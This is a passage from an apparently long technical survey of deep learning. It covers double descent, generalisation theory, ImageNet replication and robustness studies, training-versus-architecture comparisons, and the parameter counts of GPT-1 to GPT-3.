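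Adding data moves the threshold to larger models, so a network that was well above it can end up at the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers to translate German into English on 4,000 and on 18,000 sentence pairs. The larger dataset usually gave better results, but for some model sizes 4.5 times as much data made the translations worse. In convolutional networks near the threshold, quadrupling the number of images did not improve results.

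"Deep Double Descent" hypothesises that well above the threshold at which a model can just fit its training data, any change that increases effective complexity lowers test error. The paper does not define "well above" exactly, so the claim is hard to refute, but the disappointing test error of the 1,202-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 does not fit it easily.

Double descent often disappears when training stops at the best moment, although Nakkiran and colleagues found an exception in ResNets on CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that practices like this may explain why studies of how language models and vision Transformers improve with size generally do not find double descent. The peak in test error is a risk for networks trained until they barely fit their data, which engineers seldom aim for.

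The pattern is also older than its name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work from 1989 on simple linear classifiers.

### A worked example

Linear regression produces the same peak, and there one can calculate the error exactly. Suppose each example has p inputs, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Such inputs are called isotropic because they vary equally in every direction. The label is

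y = x · β + ε

where β holds the true coefficients and ε is noise with variance σ². There are n = 100 training examples, which form the rows of a matrix X. With these inputs, the expected squared error on a new example exceeds the unavoidable σ² by the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

When p is below n, least squares has a single solution. It differs from β by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, and the average excess error is

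σ² · p / (n − p − 1)

When p is above n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. The minimum-norm rule picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The excess error then has two parts:

σ² · n / (p − n − 1) + ‖β‖² · (1 − n/p)

The first part is due to noise, and the second is squared bias. The bias arises because 100 examples span only 100 of the p directions in which the coefficients could point, and the rule sets the estimate to zero in the others. On average, the estimate misses a fraction 1 − n/p of the true coefficients' squared length, ‖β‖². The table sets both σ² and ‖β‖² to 1.

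| Parameters p | Noise term | Bias term | Excess error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.0 |

Near p = 100, the training examples hardly vary in some directions. The fit divides by those tiny variations, which greatly magnifies the noise. With many more parameters than examples, the noise spreads thinly over all the coefficients and does little harm.

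The model with 1,000 parameters still does far worse than the one with ten. Adding parameters reduces the noise term but raises the bias, and at 1,000 parameters the excess error is about 1, the same as always predicting zero. The extra parameters bring no new information, because every model in this example can represent the truth and the total strength of the signal stays the same. In the random-feature models, extra features allowed a better approximation to the kernel machine, which predicted well. A second descent that ends below the first requires some gain of this kind as well as falling noise.

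The formulas also reproduce the increase in error that extra data can cause, which *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) studied for a fixed number of parameters. With p = 110 and the same signal and noise, the formulas give an excess error of 1.4 for 50 examples, 11 for 100 and 1.2 for 200.

### The implicit bias of gradient descent

In linear regression, gradient descent that starts with all coefficients at zero finds the minimum-norm perfect fit without any added constraint. Each step changes the coefficients by a multiple of one training example's inputs, so they always remain a weighted sum of the training inputs, b = Xᵀα. A perfect fit requires Xb = y, and therefore XXᵀα = y. When the rows of X are independent, this equation has only one solution, which gives the minimum-norm coefficients. When a training procedure favours some perfect fits over others without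 an explicit rule, researchers call this an implicit bias.

Zhang and colleagues found that this preference can work well. A kernel machine that fitted the MNIST training labels exactly, with no regularisation, had a test error of 1.2%. First transforming the images with wavelets, which pick out local patterns at different scales, halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. They concluded that a small norm does not predict generalisation and is only "a very small piece" of the explanation.

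The evidence that gradient descent explains generalisation is even weaker for deep networks. The same algorithm trained the convolutional and fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, yet one of them generalised 35 percentage points better than another. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, also cites experiments that changed the algorithm. Geiping and colleagues trained large ResNets using the whole training set at each step, instead of the small random batches of SGD, and did nearly as well. Chiang and colleagues used no gradients, drawing parameters at random until they found a network with a low training loss. Its accuracy on new examples was competitive with that of networks trained by SGD.

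Wilson infers that, among parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise well vastly outnumber those that generalise badly. The imbalance may be even greater in larger networks. If Wilson is right, most of the explanation lies in the architecture and the data. The random-draw experiment is strong evidence that gradient descent is not always necessary, but the method is practical only for small problems, because the chance of drawing a good fit shrinks rapidly as the number of examples grows. SGD could still contribute more to generalisation in networks of ordinary size.

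### Bounds based on compression

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") offers guarantees that do not depend on the size of the whole class of functions. Before seeing the data, one gives every function h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most one. In the simplest bound of this type, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

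Here "test error" means the error over the whole distribution. Functions with a larger prior weight P(h) get a tighter guarantee. If the prior favours functions with short descriptions, a network that compresses to C bits has ln(1/P(h)) of at most about C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C. This term depends on the size of the compressed file instead of the number of parameters.

For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, storing the small Inception network's 1.65 million parameters at 32 bits each makes the added term 19, far too large to be useful. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters. Under the simple formula, a network with no training errors would have to be compressed to about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, to achieve that bound. This is only a rough indication, because their PAC-Bayes method differs in its details.

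The same formula distinguishes true labels from random ones. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and except by rare chance, a network that has memorised them all takes at least as many bits to describe. The added term is then at least 1.07, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues had said that a precise sense in which large networks are simple was still missing. Wilson therefore considers compressed size to provide one for large networks trained on real data.

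Compression bounds come closer to actual error rates than the capacity bounds do, and Wilson reports that some become tighter as networks grow. But researchers can calculate them only after training, once they know how far the network compresses, and the bounds do not explain why training produces a compressible network. Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger models seem to favour compressible solutions.

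### How well the proposed measures predict generalisation

Each explanation suggests a number to compare across networks, such as the norm of the weights or the sharpness of the solution (how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly). Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 such measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and checked whether each measure rose and fell with the generalisation gap. Many measures based on norms predicted the gap poorly, and some tended to fall as the gap grew. Measures based on sharpness, including some from PAC-Bayes theory, predicted it best.

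*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) objected that an average over many comparisons can hide consistent failures. It instead examined how each measure performed under the conditions that suited it least. Every measure, including those with good averages, failed badly for some change in the training settings. A measure can therefore be useful for comparing networks that differ in one respect but misleading when they differ in another, so its successes are weak evidence that the property it measures causes good generalisation.

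Another problem with sharpness is that rescaling a network's weights can often make its solution look sharper or flatter without changing the function it computes. Wilson accepts this objection but still regards flatness as informative, because weights that tolerate small changes can be written with fewer digits and so compress better.

Wilson's preferred indicator is effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in which the data firmly determine the parameters:

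N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

The λᵢ measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and α is a constant that sets what counts as sharp. As an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 became wider, N and the test loss both rose up to the threshold and then fell. Wilson says the same explanation holds for linear models. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar dispute this in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), because N does not fall in linear regression once parameters outnumber examples. The worked example supports them, since its non-zero λᵢ grow as inputs are added, and N rises towards 100 while the noise term falls.

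### Counting the parameters a model uses

Curth and colleagues also question whether double descent contradicts the classical curve. They re-examined the experiments by Belkin and colleagues that did not involve neural networks, and found that in each one the method of adding parameters changed exactly where the second descent began.

The decision tree experiment is the clearest example. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort examples into groups called leaves. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree. Once it could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging several full-grown trees. Error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as they added leaves and fell steadily as they added trees, so joining the two curves produced a double descent. Curth and colleagues moved or removed the peak by changing the point at which they switched from adding leaves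 to adding trees.

In linear regression the change is less visible. The minimum-norm solution is provably equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step condenses all p inputs into n combinations without using the labels, where n is the number of training examples. The second step fits one coefficient to each combination. Beyond the threshold, extra inputs can improve the combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

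They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. All of these models predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. If s(x) is the list of weights for an input x, the effective number of parameters is

n × average of ‖s(x)‖²

over the inputs of interest. For a method that averages the k nearest examples it equals n/k. Measured on new inputs, it falls beyond the threshold, and plotting test error against it turned the double descents back into U-shaped curves. Measured on the training inputs, it stays at n in the regression case, because each training example simply predicts its own label. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, adds that double descent occurs only in the error on new inputs. Much of classical statistics studied the error on the original inputs with fresh noise, so the two results concern different quantities.

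Allerbo and Schön (2026) reply in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* that the effective number is closely tied to test error by definition, so it can never produce a double descent. The worked example supports this, because the noise in a prediction has variance σ²‖s(x)‖², which makes the effective number on new inputs 100 times the noise term. It is about 11 for both the model with ten parameters and the model with 1,000, although the second has nine times the excess error. The measure explains the peak in noise very well, but it does not show which of these two models is better.

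Allerbo and Schön propose a measure that does not use the test error. It starts from a list of features for each input, which for a neural network are the rates at which its output changes with each parameter. The complexity is

1 − average of cos²(angle between the features of two inputs)

The complexity is 0 when all inputs have the same features, so the model cannot treat them differently, and 1 when their features are at right angles, so the model can adjust each prediction separately. When test error was plotted against this measure, double descent remained for random-feature models and random forests, which average many trees. It disappeared for neural networks, whose complexity eventually fell as they gained parameters.

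Allerbo and Schön also found a possible flaw in Belkin and colleagues' original network experiment on MNIST. Belkin and colleagues had started each small network from the trained weights of the next smaller one but started the large networks from random weights, and the second descent began exactly where the method changed. When Allerbo and Schön used random weights throughout on CIFAR-10, double descent still appeared as the number of neurons grew, so the change of method cannot account for every case.

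Curth and colleagues had limited their claim to models other than deep networks. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar later applied a similar measure to neural networks in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024). On CIFAR-10, the effective number of parameters on new images fell as networks grew past the threshold, while the number on training images kept rising. By two quite different measures, then, adding parameters to a neural network beyond a certain size can make the function it learns less complex. For random features and forests, the two measures give different results, so the conclusion depends on how complexity is defined.

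### Soft preferences and the meaning of simplicity

Wilson goes further and argues that none of these phenomena is peculiar to deep learning or especially mysterious. The central idea is a soft inductive bias. Instead of excluding complicated functions, a model can include all of them and prefer simpler ones that fit the data equally well. Wilson's example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x:

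loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. The model uses high powers only when low ones cannot fit the data. A polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty fitted smooth data sensibly and could also fit pure noise exactly, as the networks of Zhang and colleagues had. Across three problems and various amounts of data, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same degree.

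Gaussian processes, a long-established statistical method, gave similar results in the experiment with partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels. Double descent also occurs in other statistical methods, and *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) finds it in estimators that average over possible parameters. Wilson thinks neural networks are distinctive mainly in other ways, above all in learning which inputs to treat as similar.

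These examples are good evidence that a model can fit noise perfectly and still generalise well, without any property special to neural networks. They explain less about why a particular network succeeds, because Wilson chose the polynomial's penalty and could write it down, whereas nobody has an equivalent formula for a ResNet's bias towards some solutions over others. Wilson acknowledges that researchers are only beginning to understand how size and other factors shape this bias.

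Sterkenburg and colleagues make a more basic objection to explanations that appeal to simplicity, including those of Belkin and Wilson. In classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of functions, and a theorem connects a limited class to a small generalisation gap. In the newer explanations, an individual function is simple if it is smooth, has a small norm or has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. Such simplicity also depends on the description language, since a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another.

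Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that compression bounds can explain generalisation only with an assumption about the data, because the bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior. Wilson supports this assumption by citing Goldblum and colleagues, who found that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. The assumption is therefore plausible for the data they examined, but it is still an empirical claim.

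Sterkenburg and colleagues consider two possible sources of such a match. The world might be simple, though they find this explanation too sweeping to explain much, or people might make datasets simpler in how they select, label and standardise examples. In either case, a preference that helps on one kind of data can hurt on another. Choosing the smallest norm worked well on handwritten digits, but in the regression example, where the signal was spread evenly over every input, the 1,000-parameter model chosen this way did no better than a constant guess.

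## Testing image models on new pictures and under equal training, 2018 to 2026

By 2018, researchers had spent almost a decade choosing and tuning image networks on the same few test images, so it was unclear whether the networks did well even on new pictures from the same source as their training data. Rising scores might have reflected adaptation to those test images, or better training methods rather than better architectures. From 2019, several groups tested these possibilities by collecting new pictures and retraining old networks.

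### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that the originals came from. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period to the originals. They showed new and original pictures together in grids of 48 to workers on Mechanical Turk, who selected those that showed the named class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. For each class, the researchers picked ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals. These 10,000 pictures are known as ImageNet-V2.

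Every network was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and mostly by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These drops far exceed the sampling error of about one point. The table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Original pictures | New pictures | Fall (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
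| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 11.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The ranking hardly changed. ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place and AlexNet in 64th, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

On ImageNet, each point gained on the old pictures went with a gain of 1.11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 1.69 points. If the later networks had owed their higher scores to adaptation to the old test images, they would have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not detect adaptation that inflated every network's score equally.

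They also conclude that more accurate models are more robust, but this depends on how one measures the loss. PNASNet lost fewer percentage points than AlexNet, yet its error rate rose by 63% (from 17.1% to 27.8%), while AlexNet's rose by 29%. A simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration helps to explain the slope:

accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)]

Here, s is a network's skill, μ and σ are the mean and spread of the pictures' difficulty, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Making every picture harder by the same amount reduces the number in square brackets equally for all networks. A reduction of 0.35 would lower one network from 56.5% to 42.6% and another from 82.9% to 72.6%, which gives a slope of 1.14. If the new pictures were simply harder, the slope would therefore be about 1.1. Such a slope is good evidence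 that the progress was real, but not that newer networks coped better with the change.

### Whether the new pictures were harder

The rule for choosing pictures changed average accuracy by about 14 points, as much as separated all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks that Recht and colleagues tested. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class, 3.2 points lower on pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 11.8 points lower on pictures with matched selection frequencies. All three sets came from the same pool, and the researchers had checked the labels by hand.

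Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable a picture is. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr pool contained many poor ones, so a Flickr picture with a high score was more likely than an ImageNet one to have scored well by luck. The paper compares this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. After ten tosses each, a few fair coins will have landed heads every time and appear to match, but further tosses would expose them. The bias should grow with fewer workers. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

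Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Reweighting the new pictures by the new frequencies reduced the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because frequencies based on 40 workers are still noisy, Engstrom and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of the noise, which left 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained. The corrected slope was 1.01 ± 0.09, so a point gained on the old test still corresponded to about a point on the new one, but better networks no longer appeared to have an advantage.

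The estimate of 3.6 points depends on assumptions about how selection frequencies are distributed. It also does not account for some workers selecting pictures more readily than others. Engstrom and colleagues think that correcting for this might explain more of the fall.

Scoring also contributes to the accuracy gap between the old and new pictures, because many ImageNet pictures have more than one valid label and the usual test accepts only one. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compared 315 networks on both sets. When any valid label counted as correct, the gap ranged from 0 to 11 points, with 78 networks below one point. Under a measure that also considers whether a network finds the other valid labels, the range narrowed to 0 to 6 points. The paper attributes the usual gap largely to single-label scoring, but all but four networks still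 had a gap of at least one point under the second measure.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

ImageNet-V2 imitates the original test set, but many pictures in practical use differ from it much more. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on several sets of unaltered photographs, including ImageNet-V2, frames from videos, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. They wanted to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 76% does slightly better on the shifted pictures than one that falls from 80% to 75%, but it has lost far more. Their measure, effective robustness, is

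ρ = accuracy on shifted pictures − β(accuracy on standard pictures)

where β is the shifted accuracy that models trained only on ImageNet, without special measures, typically reach at a given standard accuracy.

The 78 models used to fit β ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and on ImageNet-V2 they lay almost exactly on one curve. Newer architectures did better on shifted pictures, but only by as much as their higher standard accuracy predicted.

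The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and their advantage was small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on the dataset shifts, and models trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures scored −0.23. One of the best models, an enlarged EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra pictures, lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of the usual ImageNet training set. The smaller training sets reduced accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, which suggests that the variety of the pictures may matter more than their number.

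Tests with artificially altered pictures were a poor substitute for tests with new photographs. Effective robustness to noise, blur and simulated weather correlated only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Networks trained on pictures with tiny changes designed to mislead them had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on video frames, but ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

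In more recent tests, too, size alone added little robustness. *CNS-Bench* (2025) measured accuracy as changes to the pictures grew stronger. Four sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet, lost 4 or 5 points on average, with hardly any difference between the smallest and the largest. A large vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them with the Transformer architecture, lost only 1 point. It came from the CLIP family, whose models learned from pictures and captions on the web. The web data cannot fully explain the smaller loss, because CLIP models built on ResNets lost 4 points, about as much as ConvNeXt.

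Web-scale training also makes older tests harder to interpret, because a model may have been trained on the same distortions. *LAION-C* (2025) therefore introduced six new types of distortion, and found that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. Models have advanced well beyond those of 2020 on artificial distortions, but this does not show that they handle every natural change equally well.

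### Shortcut learning

A network can also do well on a test by using a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails under other conditions. In the paper's toy example, a fully connected network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. It easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. A convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because its design largely disregards position.

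Real datasets offer many such opportunities. Networks have recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. One system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

An ordinary test set cannot expose these rules, because the misleading pattern appears there too. ImageNet-V2 has the same weakness, since its pictures came from the same website through similar searches. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not remove shortcuts, because systematic biases persist in them. This may be partly why extra training data improved robustness so inconsistently in the tests by Taori and colleagues.

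*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. This revises the well-known claim by Geirhos and colleagues that standard networks rely strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape, so that they label a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant. Such pictures force a choice between conflicting cues. The 2025 study instead suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured how much performance fell. Newer training methods or architectures substantially reduced the dependence on local shape. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

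### Old networks with new training

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) measured the effects of training and architecture separately on a 200-layer ResNet. With its usual training, the network had a top-1 accuracy of 79.0%. Better training alone raised this to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture then raised it to 83.4%. Training therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the 4.4-point gain.

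That share is for all the methods combined, because they interact. Training for 350 passes through the data instead of 90 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points because the network overfitted, and the longer training helped only with stronger regularisation. Adding dropout lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, but then reducing weight decay raised it by 1.5. The answer to the old question of whether to deepen or widen a network also depended on training. Bello and colleagues recommend adding layers where overfitting is a risk, as in long training runs, and widening the network otherwise.

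Size still mattered with better training. On pictures held back from the training set, a 50-layer ResNet scored 79.7% and a 200-layer ResNet 82.5% without added regularisation. With the best combination of regularisation methods, they scored 82.7% and 85.5%. Both gained 3.0 points, so the larger network kept its 2.8-point lead, although it also used slightly larger images.

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) looked for the best way to train the standard ResNet-50 without changing its architecture. Kaiming He and colleagues' original procedure gives 75.3% accuracy, and a widely used later version gives 76.1%. The new procedure reached 80.4%, a gain of 4.3 points over the later version that came entirely from training. It blended pairs of training pictures, altered the pictures more strongly and used a different loss function and optimiser. It also made 600 passes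 through the data instead of 90, so some of the gain came from extra computation. But a shorter procedure, with 100 passes on smaller pictures, reached 78.1%. Because the pictures were smaller, it needed a little over half the computation of the 90-pass training, so about half of the gain required no extra computation.

Wightman and colleagues then applied the 600-pass procedure to other networks without adjusting it. The "earlier training" column gives the accuracy previously reported for each network.

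| Network | Parameters (millions) | Earlier training | New training | New training, ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 76.1% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 78.3% | 82.0% | 70.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 77.1% | 77.0% | 65.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.0 | 82.9% | 81.6% | 70.8% |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 86.6 | 81.8% | 80.4% | 69.4% |

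The retrained ResNet-50 beat the earlier ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters. But under equal training, deeper ResNets were still more accurate on both the original and the new pictures. Retraining raised ResNet-152's accuracy by 3.7 points on the original pictures. On ImageNet-V2, its accuracy was 3.6 points above the score that Recht and colleagues had measured before the retraining.

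In the table, EfficientNet-B4's lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from 6.8 points to 2.5 if each network is judged by the better of its two results. Better training thus accounts for nearly two-thirds of the original lead, and the rest may come from architecture or from EfficientNet's larger input pictures.

Training every network with the same procedure can still be unfair, because the procedure may suit one design better than another. Wightman and colleagues tuned separate 300-pass procedures for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 led by 79.9% to 79.6% when both networks used the ResNet procedure, but DeiT-S led by 80.4% to 79.2% when both used the other. They also trained 100 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random starting point and order of examples. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, so a lead of 0.3 points in a single run is weak evidence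 that one network is better.

Metric learning, in which a network learns to place similar pictures close together so that a search can find them, had the same problem. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many papers reported relative improvements of more than 100% over a loss function from 2006. Some had compared a new loss on ResNet-50 with older ones on GoogLeNet, a weaker starting point, and most had chosen their settings on the test set. Musgrave and colleagues gave every loss the same network and tuning effort, and concluded that methods from 2006 to 2019 performed similarly. On bird pictures, the 2006 loss returned a correct top result in 68.1% of searches, the highest share of any loss. The best newer loss beat it on cars, by 85.5% to 81.8%, and on shop products, by 76.2% to 73.1%, but these gains were a small fraction of what the papers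 had reported.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers overtook convolutional networks on many tests in the early 2020s, partly because they were trained on very large datasets. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that competed with the leading transformers by combining design choices researchers had already tried separately.

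In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers trained using similar amounts of computation. They trained NFNets, purely convolutional networks from 2021, on about four billion labelled pictures, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The largest reached 90.3% accuracy after 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and 90.4% with a change to the fine-tuning. Three vision transformers that other teams had trained on a similar collection scored between 90.2% and 90.45%, using an estimated 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours on the same chips.

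The small difference in compute between the NFNet and the transformer that needed the least depends on the hardware. On the previous generation of chips, the NFNet would have needed about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints 250, evidently in thousands) and that transformer 210,000. The result is best described as a tie. The best NFNet trained on ImageNet alone had reached 86.8%, so extra data and computation made far more difference than the choice between the two architectures.

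Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and passes gradients through its layers stably. This condition is important because, for example, the extra layers of plain deep networks became useful only with the ResNet shortcut.

Later comparisons on other tasks mostly gave similar results. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested object recognition from fragments of outlines. Among models trained only on ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and vision transformers 31.2%, a difference that chance could explain. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) tested how well networks' features predicted finger measurements from pictures of hands. With matched training, a ConvNeXt explained 40.5% of the variation and a larger vision transformer 37.9%. Training the ConvNeXt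 on ImageNet's 22,000 categories instead of 1,000 raised this to 45.5%, a larger gain than the difference between the architectures.

*CLIMP* (2026) argues that architecture can still matter more than data. It replaces the Transformer with Mamba, which processes a sequence by updating a running summary. On ImageNet-O, one of five ImageNet variants used to test robustness, its models beat a CLIP vision transformer trained on 167 times as much data. But across all five variants, its best model averaged 35.2% accuracy, only 2.0 points above the strongest transformer in the comparison.

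## Language models and the faster growth in parameters, 2018 to 2022

EfficientNet-B7, a leading image network of 2019, had about as many parameters as AlexNet, but language models grew much faster. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018. GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020, about 1,500 times as many.

### How a Transformer's size follows from its shape

The GPT models are Transformers that predict the next token in a text. A table called the embedding maps each token to a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each consisting of an attention block and a feed-forward block. The layers have the same structure, but each has its own weights.

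The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. It multiplies each token's list by three d × d grids of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the second token's value the block adds to the first. A fourth d × d grid transforms the result, so the block has 4d² weights. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It expands the list to 4d numbers, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the list back to d, which takes two grids of 4d² weights each. A model with n layers therefore has about

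N ≈ 12 × n × d²

parameters outside its embeddings. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give this formula, which ignores biases and other small terms.

| Model | Year | Layers | Width | Formula | Reported total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 12 | 768 | 0.085 billion | 0.117 billion |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 48 | 1,600 | 1.47 billion | 1.5 billion |
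| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 173.9 billion | 175 billion |

GPT-3's embeddings, for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 2,048 positions in the text, add 0.6 billion parameters. This brings the total to 174.6 billion, the exact count its designers give in an appendix. Embeddings make up more than a quarter of GPT-1's parameters but only 0.4% of GPT-3's. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter count, N, because the loss then followed a much cleaner trend.

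Each weight in the formula is used in one multiply-accumulate per token, so parameter count is a good guide to a Transformer's computation per token, unlike in AlexNet. Comparing queries with keys adds some arithmetic, but usually less than 10% of the total in models of this period.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-1 on plain text, then fine-tuned it by training it further on labelled examples of each task. The company tried to do without fine-tuning in GPT-2, but the results were mostly worse than those of fine-tuned models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a much larger model would close the gap. They included instructions and usually 10 to 100 worked examples in GPT-3's input, and left its parameters unchanged.

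Other companies had meanwhile built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, so GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). A month after GPT-3, Google described GShard, a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters.

Some researchers had doubted that further growth was worthwhile. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, doubling the size of the best model had recently added only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with them, against a previous best of 68.0%. Size was not the only reason for the improvement, because a GPT-3 version with 2.7 billion parameters also beat the earlier 17-billion-parameter model when given examples.

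GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, counting repeats, from a collection of about 500 billion. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training text, though training used less than half of them. The original paper gives the size of these filtered pages as 570 gigabytes. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) and *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) both incorrectly state that GPT-3 trained on 570 gigabytes of text, a common error in reports on the model. Its training took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, about 670,000 times as much as one run of AlexNet.

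### The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues

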